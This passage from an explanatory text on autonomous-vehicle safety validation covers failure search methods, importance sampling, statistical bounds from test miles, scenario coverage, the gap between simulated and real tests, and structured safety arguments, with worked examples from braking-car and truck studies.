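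*Reinforcement learning* produces a rule, called a policy, for choosing the next disturbance from the current state. For the braking car, a good policy is to cause a miss as long as the car is not braking. The policy still works if the obstacle appears at 60 m, whereas an optimiser would have to start again with a longer sequence.

| Method | What it produces | What the simulator must allow | Main drawback |
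|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | A complete sequence | Complete runs with a score | The possibilities multiply with the length of the run |
| Path planning | A chain of states that ends in failure | Usually a restart from a stored state | It copes badly with randomness that the tester does not control |
| Reinforcement learning | A policy | Often only a restart from the beginning | It can take many runs and delicate training |

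*Adaptive stress testing* searches for likely failures, usually with reinforcement learning. At each step, the reward is the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance, so adding rewards corresponds to multiplying probabilities. A run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty. In the braking example, the most likely failure scores 11 × ln 0.1 + 16 × ln 0.9, or about −27.0, while 27 detections in a row cause no collision and score −2.8 before the penalty. The penalty must therefore exceed 24.2, or the learner will get the highest score by avoiding collisions.

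### An aircraft study and a truck study

In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to an aircraft collision avoidance system. According to the Stanford AI Lab, they had no access to the simulator's state and could influence events only through its pseudorandom seed, a number that determines all later chance events. A manufacturer can permit such a test without revealing how its product works. The team used Monte Carlo tree search, which always starts from the initial state and runs more simulations with the opening sequences that have earned the most reward. The lab illustrates one failure that the search found but gives no failure rate, which a search for likely failures does not produce.

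A study of a commercial self-driving truck by Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, allows a comparison with ordinary sampling. They simulated another vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck on a highway and added noise to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. The noise along the road had a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance. They tried adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. The latter trains a generative network on noise sequences, keeps the 30% of runs that came closest to a collision, retrains on those and repeats.

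| Method | Runs evaluated | Runs ending in collision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | 26 h 14 min |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 5 h 32 min |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | 3 h 53 min |

Each search method had also used 1,000 training runs, so the saving is smaller than the table suggests, but it is still real because plain sampling found no failures. Under the same plain sampling, a simple driver model popular in academic research crashed in 40.1% of runs, so success on such models was poor evidence that these searches would work on a commercial truck.

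Both algorithms learned to choose noise that causes collisions, so 94.6% and 3.1% are not estimates of how often the truck crashes. The collisions that adaptive stress testing found mostly followed one pattern. The diffusion method found more varied collisions, and the noise that caused them was far more likely. It found nine collisions in 300 runs, and Warner and colleagues attribute five of them to the planner. In the other four, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

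They set the noise model as an upper limit for sensors instead of measuring the noise of real ones, and argue that a truck whose sensor stays within that limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. However, their model scores the noise at each moment separately. A real sensor may stay within the limit and still err in the same direction for several seconds, which could be worse for the truck than larger errors that cancel out.

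### When a search finds nothing

The truck study also tried different settings of the learning rate, which controls how strongly each run changes the policy. With the same truck and scenario, 96% of 300 runs ended in a collision at a learning rate of 0.0003, but only 3% did at 0.001 and at 0.00005. A team that started with a poor setting could have concluded that the truck was much harder to crash than it was.

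How much a tester learns from a search that finds nothing therefore depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a certain kind of fault. If the search would find the fault 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 5%. If it would find the fault only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. Engineers can estimate how likely a search is to find a fault by planting faults and counting how many it finds, but real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

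Coverage measures are another way to judge a search. One of them, *dispersion*, is the radius of the largest ball in the space of disturbances that contains no test. A small radius means no large region has gone untested. Corso and colleagues warn that dispersion is hard to compute when there are many disturbances. Reducing it can also take too many tests, since trying only ten values for each of 27 disturbances would take 10²⁷ tests. A failure can also occupy a region smaller than the gaps between tests. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

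### The rule of 3/n

Plain sampling finds rare failures slowly, but when it finds none, there is a simple calculation of what this means. Let r be the probability of failure in one trial. If r is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, the probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ. The bound is the value of r at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

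For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, so this bound puts its collision rate, under the assumed noise, below about 0.15%. If its true collision rate were 1 in 1,000, it would still have a 13.5% chance of completing 2,000 runs without a collision.

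Here, 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

For the same case, Corso and colleagues give a looser bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which would require 1.8 million trials to support a rate below one in 1,000, compared with 3,000 for the direct calculation. An industry standard, ISO 21448, uses the direct calculation to set the length of road tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the required distance without a hazardous event as −ln(α)/A, where A is the tolerable rate and α is the accepted risk of passing a system whose rate is higher than A. With α at 5%, this is about 3/A. Developers must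 also argue that the test routes sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous situations.

### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known application of this calculation is by Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, they would have to drive

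n = 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years. A single death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

Of the claims that Kalra and Paddock consider, this one requires the least driving. To estimate the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, testers would have to record about 96 deaths, because the relative error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Injury and crash rates can be estimated over shorter distances because injuries and crashes are more common.

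| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no events during the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All these figures assume that every mile carries the same risk. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this may hold when the vehicle doesn't change and its conditions are statistically stable, but that developers update their cars and move them to new places during testing. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that such changes may require even more miles. They also treat the human death rate as fixed, although it had been 1.73 per 100 million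 miles in 1994.

Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them since March, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but the two are not equivalent because Waymo's driving conditions changed as the service spread from city to city. At Waymo's recent pace, one version of the car would have to remain unchanged for over 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and for 44 years to cover the 8.8 billion.

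Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, but it does have enough for injuries. The company counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and a research institute funded by US car insurers found 81% fewer over 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Still, the results fit RAND's prediction that road driving can settle questions about injuries long before questions about deaths. But Waymo collected most of this evidence while it was already carrying passengers, so it could not have supported the original decision to let the cars drive.

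### Adding what engineers already know

RAND's calculation starts from nothing, as if nobody had examined the car before it took to the road. Zhao and colleagues let an assessor include earlier evidence, such as verification of the car's safety monitors, without having to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some ambitious target ε. Many beliefs are compatible with this statement, and the method uses the least favourable of them. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the rate is below a required bound r is then at least

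θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

Take RAND's death rate as r and a target 100 times better as ε. The formula gives these distances for a probability of 95%:

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets the target | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who begins with even odds needs almost the same distance as RAND calculated. Strong earlier evidence cuts that distance by three quarters, but few developers could drive even the remainder before approval. The assessor also needs a basis for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems with similar verification later turned out to be free of safety faults, but learned driving software has only a short record of that kind.

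The operational data can also be too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a hypothetical monitor that decides whether to interrupt the car's plan. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes twice without need and overlooks two dangers. If the log records only "four errors", the monitor could have overlooked anywhere from zero to four dangers, and the 95% upper limit on the rate of overlooked dangers lies between 6 and 18 in 100,000. Salako and Muhammad find that even attempts to use such data conservatively can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They add that successive decisions are often related, so treating them as independent trials is an approximation at best.

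### Importance sampling, worked through

In a simulator, testers can make dangerous conditions more common than they are on the road and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a system fails whenever a single disturbance exceeds 4, and the disturbance follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The failure probability is then about 3.2 in 100,000.

Plain sampling estimates the failure probability, P_fail, as the share of runs that fail. For rare failures, the relative error after n runs is about 1/√(n × P_fail), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If P_fail is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, that takes about 3.2 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that a failure probability of 10⁻ᵏ takes about 10ᵏ⁺² runs.

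*Importance sampling* draws the disturbances from another distribution q, the *proposal*, under which failures are common. Each failure then counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x), so that a disturbance drawn too often counts for less:

P̂ = (1/n) × Σ 1{xᵢ causes a failure} × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

This estimate is correct on average because sampling x from q introduces a factor q(x) that cancels the q(x) in the weight. The method requires q to give some probability to every disturbance that can cause a failure.

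Let q be a normal distribution centred at 4, again with standard deviation 1. About half of the runs now fail. The weight works out as

p(x)/q(x) = exp(−x²/2 + (x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x)

Here are five illustrative draws:

| Disturbance | Failure? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | No | 0 |
| 4.1 | Yes | 0.000225 |
| 4.6 | Yes | 0.000030 |
| 3.7 | No | 0 |
| 5.3 | Yes | 0.000002 |

The contributions add up to 0.000257. Dividing by five gives an estimate of 5.1 in 100,000, which is the right order of magnitude. Five plain runs would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

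The number of runs needed for a relative error of 10% depends on how much the contributions vary. The average of their squares is e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, which is about 5.5 × P_fail². Subtracting the square of the average leaves a variance of 4.5 × P_fail² per run. The relative error over n runs is √(4.5/n), which reaches 10% at about 450 runs, one seven-thousandth of the number plain sampling needs.

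In theory, an even better proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probability, and a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing it requires P_fail, the number the tester is trying to find.

### A second way to fail

If the system also fails when the disturbance falls below −3, and nobody knows this, the true failure probability is about 138 in 100,000, over forty times higher than before. The proposal centred at 4 produces a value below −3 about once in 780 billion draws. The 450 runs will therefore give the old answer of about 3.2 in 100,000, with the same apparent error of 10%. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because one of those rare draws would have a weight of at least e²⁰, enough to raise the estimated probability above one million.

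*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns harmful outputs of language models, calls this problem "under-coverage" and notes that it can ruin an estimate even when the proposal makes failures more frequent. Testers commonly look for very large weights as a warning sign, but these appear only after a draw lands in the neglected region, and in this case no draw will land there.

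Combining importance sampling with plain sampling partly solves this problem. In this example, 3,000 ordinary runs would have a 98% chance of showing at least one failure below −3. If half of all draws come from p itself, no weight can exceed 2, so one unexpected failure can no longer badly distort the estimate. But ordinary runs reveal only fairly common failures. If the second way to fail were as rare as the first, the rule of 3/n implies that testers would need about 95,000 ordinary runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

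Tests that concentrate on dangerous scenarios have a similar weakness, because somebody has to know which scenarios are dangerous. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) uses simple statistical models to compare such testing with driving ordinary miles, and finds that neither is always better.

### Approaching a rare failure in steps

Few real systems have a single disturbance and a known threshold, so the algorithm has to find the dangerous region itself. *Subset simulation* does so in stages. In the example with the threshold of 4, one ordinary draw in ten exceeds 1.28. Of those, one in ten exceeds 2.33, of those one in ten exceeds 3.09, and of those one in ten exceeds 3.72. About 32% of the draws above 3.72 also exceed 4. Multiplying gives

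0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32 = 3.2 in 100,000

Each stage estimates a probability large enough to measure with a modest number of runs. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error would be about 20% if the runs were independent. In practice it is larger, because the algorithm creates each stage's runs by modifying those kept from the previous stage.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing automated driving, recommends this technique for estimating how often a system fails in realistic traffic. Practitioners who commented on the review already used similar methods but regarded the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) aims to make such estimates more trustworthy. It proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs, whereas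 the usual error calculation is reliable only for a large number. The guarantee limits how far the estimate may be from the true failure probability, with a stated level of confidence.

### When the disturbance model is mistaken

Even such a guarantee applies only to the failure probability under p, and p may not match conditions on the road. If the disturbance in the worked example has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of the assumed 1, the probability that it exceeds 4 is about 14 in 100,000, over four times the calculated value. More runs would not correct this error, because they would only bring the estimate closer to the calculated value.

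Wrong assumptions about how disturbances occur together can cause far larger errors. The braking car's ODD does not rule out fog. Suppose one encounter in a thousand takes place in fog, where the detector misses the obstacle in nine pictures out of ten. Its overall miss rate is still about 10%, so a tester who measures only that rate would not detect the problem. But in fog, the probability of eleven successive misses is 31%. The car therefore hits the obstacle in about 3 of every 10,000 encounters, roughly 30 million times the rate calculated by assuming that misses are independent.

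## When simulated tests count as evidence

A tester who simulates the braking car only in clear weather will not see the collisions that happen in fog. Adding fog helps only if the simulated detector misses obstacles about as often as the real one does. Simulated tests are therefore evidence about how the car will behave on the road only if they cover the right situations and the simulator is accurate enough to give the same result as a road test.

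### From a description to a single test

A *scene* is a snapshot of a road and everyone on it, and a *scenario* describes how one scene leads to the next. Engineers write scenarios at four levels of detail, which *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces back to PEGASUS, a German research project. A test that Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* can illustrate them:

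- *Functional*: a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates on the way.
- *Abstract*: the same description in a form that a computer can read.
- *Logical*: the pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 m and then hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds.
- *Concrete*: she sets off after 10.54 seconds, walks 4.50 m and hesitates for 2.67 seconds.

Only a concrete scenario can run as a test, and each step towards a concrete scenario leaves something out. A pedestrian who hesitates and then turns back fits the functional scenario, but no values of the three parameters can reproduce her behaviour. Test equipment can also limit the scenario. Fremont and colleagues first wanted the pedestrian to start moving when the car came within a certain distance, but the equipment that moved their dummy did not support this, so they used a time delay.

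### Coverage-driven verification

In *coverage-driven verification*, which chip designers used before carmakers did, engineers track what their tests have covered. They choose the conditions that matter in the ODD, divide each into a few values and treat every combination of values as a cell. They then record whether each cell has passed its tests, failed them or not been tested, and direct new tests to the untested cells.

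Suppose the braking car's engineers distinguish three kinds of visibility and three kinds of light, and run 120 tests:

| | Daylight | Dusk | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 runs, all passed | Never tried | Never tried |
| Haze | Never tried | 40 runs, all passed | Never tried |
| Fog | Never tried | Never tried | 40 runs, 2 failed |

Every row and every column contains tests, so a report that lists each condition separately shows 100% coverage. Yet only three of the nine combinations have any tests. Nobody has tested fog in daylight, when scattered sunlight may dazzle the camera. The engineers also cannot tell whether fog, darkness or both together caused the two failures.

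Ten conditions with five values each produce about 9.8 million cells, one for each combination of values. A common compromise is to require only that every pair of values from two different conditions occurs together in at least one test. There are 1,125 such pairs, and each test contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. These tests can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions take particular values together.

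A cell may contain a failure even when every test run in it passes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* points out that any division of a continuous quantity, such as visibility, is arbitrary. "Fog" could mean visibility of 200 m or 20 m. Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 concrete tests of the pedestrian scenario, and the car came too close to the pedestrian in about 2% of them. If a team had treated the whole scenario as one cell and run a single random test, it would have had about a 98% chance of recording a pass.

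Engineers also have to think of the conditions to simulate. VV Methods (2024), a German research project that builds on PEGASUS, claims that its method can give a "sufficiently complete" representation of an urban ODD with a finite set of logical scenarios. The method also checks during validation that no unknown scenario turns up. By the rule of 3/n, if 3,000 randomly chosen encounters on the road include nothing new, engineers can be 95% confident that scenarios missing from their list make up less than 0.1% of encounters. But even that may be too many, since fog made up only 0.1% of the braking car's encounters and caused nearly all its collisions.

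### Coverage and representativeness

A test suite may include every situation that occurs on the road, but in different proportions. How often each situation allowed by the ODD occurs in actual use is what software engineers call the *operational profile*. A suite is *representative* if its situations occur in roughly the same proportions as in the operational profile.

If half of the braking car's tests take place in fog, about 16% of them end in a collision, compared with about 3 in 10,000 encounters on the road. Engineers can correct for the difference if they know how common each logical scenario is. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* gives the formula

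θ = θ₁·Op₁ + θ₂·Op₂ + … + θₙ·Opₙ

where θᵢ is the probability of failure within logical scenario i, and Opᵢ is that scenario's share of the operational profile. For the car, this is its collision rate in fog times the share of fog, 0.31 × 0.001, plus a negligible term for clear weather.

The shares come from limited data. Earlier measures of representativeness compare the suite with a set of recordings and assume that the recordings match real road conditions. The true distribution is not known exactly, so *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares the suite with a Bayesian estimate of it.

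The difference matters most for rare conditions. Suppose 3 of 1,000 recorded encounters took place in fog. If every share of fog seemed equally plausible beforehand, there is now a 95% probability that the true share lies between about 0.11% and 0.88%. The braking car's collision rate could then be anywhere from 3 to 27 in 10,000, even if the engineers know exactly how it performs in fog. New roads and roadworks also change the operational profile over time.

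### The case for a statistical foundation

Developers favour scenario tests because driving hundreds of millions of miles before approval is impractical. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* argues that developers cannot yet say when to stop testing or how much risk remains when they do. It says they also don't know whether their tests improve safety more than ordinary driving would, or how simulator errors affect the result. The paper argues that software engineers have studied similar questions for decades, and that AV developers could reuse some of their answers.

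Finding many faults may do little for safety. In a study of large IBM systems, over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred such faults hardly makes the system more reliable. Tests drawn from the operational profile tend to find the faults that cause failures most often.

A simple model shows when each approach works better. Suppose the car has one fault, which occurs in a single logical scenario and makes the car fail in 1% of that scenario's concrete versions. Testers can afford 10,000 runs. They either draw them at random from the operational profile or divide them equally among 100 logical scenarios. With equal division, the faulty scenario gets 100 runs, and the chance of missing the fault is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With random draws, it depends on how common the scenario is:

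| Share of the faulty scenario on the road | Chance of missing the fault with random draws | Chance of missing it with equal division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 in 5 | 2 in a billion | 37% |

Equal division is better for scenarios that are rarer on the road than in the suite. But the fault in the first row causes a failure in only one of 100,000 encounters, compared with one in 500 for the fault in the last row. The model also assumes that the fault, once found, is completely repaired without introducing new ones.

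### The reality gap

All of this assumes that the simulator's results are accurate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) defines the *reality gap* as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. The gap creates *false confidence* when the simulator is easier than the road, because the system passes in simulation and fails in reality. When the simulator is harder, the gap creates *false alarms*, and engineers waste time on failures that would not happen on the road.

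An error in a simulation can change the result of one test without affecting another. Suppose the simulated brakes slow the car at 7.5 m/s², but the real ones slow it at only 7 m/s². The simulated car stops in 22.5 m and the real car in 23.6 m. If the car detects an obstacle 40 m away, both stop in time. If the obstacle is 23 m away, the simulated car stops half a metre short, but the real one hits it at nearly 3 m/s. Engineers can't tell from a general score for brake accuracy which test results to distrust. They have to trace how the error affects the car's behaviour and, through it, the test result, as Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend.

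Few studies have measured whether simulated and real tests reach the same verdict. The survey covers 235 studies, of which 132 compare simulated results directly with real ones. Most of the measurements concern images, other sensor data or the car's path and speed. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 report how often a system passed, failed or handed control back. The survey includes only peer-reviewed work published in English since 2018, so companies may have made more comparisons than it shows.

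A test can also be partly real. In some of the studies, a real car drives on an empty track while its software receives images of virtual traffic. This tests the real brakes and tyres, but a program still controls how the other drivers behave. In other studies, engineers feed the system images recorded on a real road, but these cannot show how the scene would have changed if the system had braked earlier.

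### From the simulator to the track

In 2020, Fremont and colleagues directly compared verdicts from simulated and real tests. They scanned part of a test site in California and built a detailed virtual copy. In both places, a car running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, met the hesitating pedestrian. The specification, G(dist > 2.5 m), required the centre of the car to always be more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian.

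From the 1,294 simulated tests, they picked seven by looking at plots of the results. The car had violated the specification in two of these, had passed in three that lay close to failures, and had passed comfortably in the other two. They then repeated each test several times on the track with a dummy:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Safe runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
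| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The track results therefore matched the simulation in 62.5% of the runs for unsafe tests and 93.3% of the runs for safe tests. One of the unsafe runs ended in a collision, after the software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The simulation had served its main purpose of helping the testers find real failures.

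The 93.3% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 15 runs. If these were independent, one unsafe run among them would be compatible with a true unsafe rate as high as 28%. Safe verdicts also far outnumber unsafe ones. If both rates applied to all the simulated tests, about 16 of the 26 unsafe tests would be unsafe on the track, but so would about 85 of the 1,268 safe ones. The 85 is probably an overestimate, because the testers deliberately chose safe tests that were close to failures. Even so, a simulator whose safe verdicts are mostly right can miss most of the tests that would be unsafe on the track.

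The outcomes also varied widely. One test was safe in simulation, with a minimum distance of 5.85 m from the dummy. On the track, the real car came within 1.94 m of the dummy on one run and 6.36 m on another. Fremont and colleagues reran four of the track runs in the simulator, using the timing the equipment had actually achieved. At the worst moment, the simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and even identical simulations differed by 1 to 4. They concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

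### Newer comparisons

Simulators have improved since 2020, but a newer simulator is not necessarily a reliable substitute for road testing. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses two simulators, one fast and simple, the other slow and detailed. It runs a sample of scenarios in both and trains a program to predict when their verdicts will agree. Later tests run in the fast simulator if the program predicts agreement, and otherwise in the detailed one. With the same computing time, this approach found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, counting only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. That makes it a better way to search for failures, but nobody compared those failures with results from the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with reality.

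*Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which nine navigation programs drove an indoor robot, both in a laboratory and in a simulation built from a scan of it. The programs' success rates in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. In nine of the 36 possible pairs, the program that did better in simulation did worse in the laboratory, so a developer who used the simulator to choose between two programs would have chosen the worse one in a quarter of cases.

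*SimVerity* (2026) focuses on false confidence, measuring how often a simulated pass is followed by an observed failure in physical deployment. It also measures agreement separately for each property, which is useful because a simulator may predict well whether a car stays in its lane but badly whether it stops for pedestrians.

### How much paired runs can support

Let m be the share of situations on the road in which the system would pass in simulation but fail in reality. Every real failure either also occurs in simulation or belongs to this share, so

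real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + m

A million simulated runs without a failure make the first term very small but do not change m. To measure m directly, engineers need pairs of simulated and real runs drawn at random from the operational profile. By the rule of 3/n, 300 pairs without a false pass support the claim that m is below 1%, and three million would be needed to support the claim that it is below one in a million. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people and half a day to set up their scenario, and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs would take six days, plus setup time for each new scenario.

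Comparing only the two failure rates is less demanding. In an invented example from *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator qualifies if the two estimates differ by at most 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. Engineers improve it and record 58 near misses in another 2,000 runs (2.9%), which is just enough to qualify. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtain a rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

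That narrow range applies only to the simulator's rate, and the rate on the road could still differ from it by about 2 points. That would be a huge error if the event were a fatal crash instead of a near miss. If 500 road scenarios contained no crash, almost any simulator without crashes would qualify. Two similar rates may also come from different failures, for example if the simulated car has trouble with cyclists and the real one with lorries. The paper acknowledges these limits and argues that engineers must combine such statistics with evidence about the simulator's physics and how its developers built it.

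### Learned simulators and generated tests

Many newer simulators learn from recorded data. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues includes 41 studies in which a program generates or alters images or other parts of the scene. Such a program could add fog to a clear recording or show a street from a new angle, so engineers can test situations their cars rarely encounter.

A simulation based on a recording is harder to validate once the tested car departs from that recording. If the car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the simulator has to generate the reaction of the driver behind, and a close match with the recording does not show that this reaction is realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues want engineers to check new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and whether different sensors show the same scene. These checks should not use any data used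 to train the simulator or the driving software. Otherwise both may have been trained on the same few recordings of fog, and the simulator would be least reliable in the conditions where the detector is weakest.

Language models can help write the tests. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for drones in which a language model turns a developer's request into a structured scenario, prepares it for a particular simulator and analyses the results. In the paper's example, a drone searching a forested canyon loses sight of a missing person during strong gusts and poor satellite reception. The model would explain the failure from the flight data and suggest further tests. Practitioners interviewed for the paper thought that automating such work could cut validation effort by 50% to 80%, but the system is an early design that nobody has yet evaluated.

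Agrawal and colleagues want developers to review everything the language model produces, because its output may include made-up explanations or doubtful diagnoses stated too confidently. A reviewer can check a drafted scenario against the original request, but will find it much harder to notice a scenario the model omitted. Language models may still improve coverage, for instance by generating a scenario with a toddler in the parking garage. They cannot make a test suite representative by themselves, because the number of generated scenarios with toddlers is not evidence of how common toddlers are in real garages.

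Outside bodies also influence which simulations count as evidence. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the situations compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, checks the simulation model and verifies some results with physical tests, but its procedure allows the simulated car to perceive its surroundings perfectly. For the braking car, such a test would examine the brakes but assume that the detector sees the obstacle at 40 m, even in fog.

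## The decision to deploy

The braking car's developer now has a proof that the car stops if it detects the obstacle at 40 m, an estimate of how often detection fails, and simulation results that only partly agree with those from the track. Somebody has to decide whether this evidence is enough to allow the car on public roads. That person also has to judge how much risk is tolerable and whether the engineers have overlooked a condition as important as fog.

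### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that somebody wants others to accept, such as "the car stops before it touches a stationary obstacle". *Evidence* is a recorded result that bears on a claim, such as a proof, a test log or an inspection report. An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim. Forty successful runs in clear daylight are evidence, but an argument that used them to support the claim that the car is safe at dusk would be weak.

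A safety case arranges these elements as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The widely used *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) draws claims as "goals", lines of argument as "strategies" and evidence as "solutions", and adds boxes for context such as the ODD. A diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list five kinds of step that an argument can take. The method of Krook and colleagues for preventing impacts with pedestrians uses all five:

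- *Concretion* makes a vague claim specific. "Acceptably safe" becomes "at most one impact at 10 to 20 km/h per 1,000,000 hours".
- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, here sensing, planning and acting.
- *Calculation* derives a number, such as the sum of the three failure probabilities.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim with one that is easier to support. "The sensing works on the road" becomes "the sensing works on recordings from the road".
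- *Evidence incorporation* attaches a result, such as the log of the tests on those recordings.

The proof justifies the decomposition, and the tests provide the evidence. The other steps depend heavily on experts, who must choose the tolerable rate and judge whether the recordings resemble real road conditions closely enough.

### What happens when a truck leaves its ODD

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) shows how a safety argument develops, using the example of an automated truck that drives into a snowstorm it was not designed to handle. The trucks run between logistics hubs, and their ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. When a truck leaves its ODD, it has to perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as pulling over and stopping, to reach a state called the *minimal risk condition*.

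In simplified wording, the argument is:

- G1: The truck does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD.
  - G1.1: The truck correctly determines the conditions around it.
    - G1.1.1: It correctly determines the type of road.
    - G1.1.2: It correctly determines whether snow is falling heavily.
  - G1.2: It compares these conditions with the permitted ones and recognises an exit from the ODD.
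  - G1.3: When it recognises an exit, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. The next table adds illustrative evidence and defeaters to the claims from Loba and colleagues.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| G1.1.1, road type | A comparison of the truck's readings with a survey of the whole route | Roadworks divert the truck onto a road that its map does not show |
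| G1.1.2, snowfall | Recordings of snowfalls, checked against separate weather measurements | Snow covers the sensor that is supposed to detect it |
| G1.2, recognising an exit | A proof that the software reports an exit whenever a value is outside its limits | The ODD leaves out a dangerous condition, such as fog |
| G1.3, manoeuvre | Track runs in which the truck stops safely after an artificial exit signal | The manoeuvre needs a hard shoulder, and ploughed snow is blocking it |

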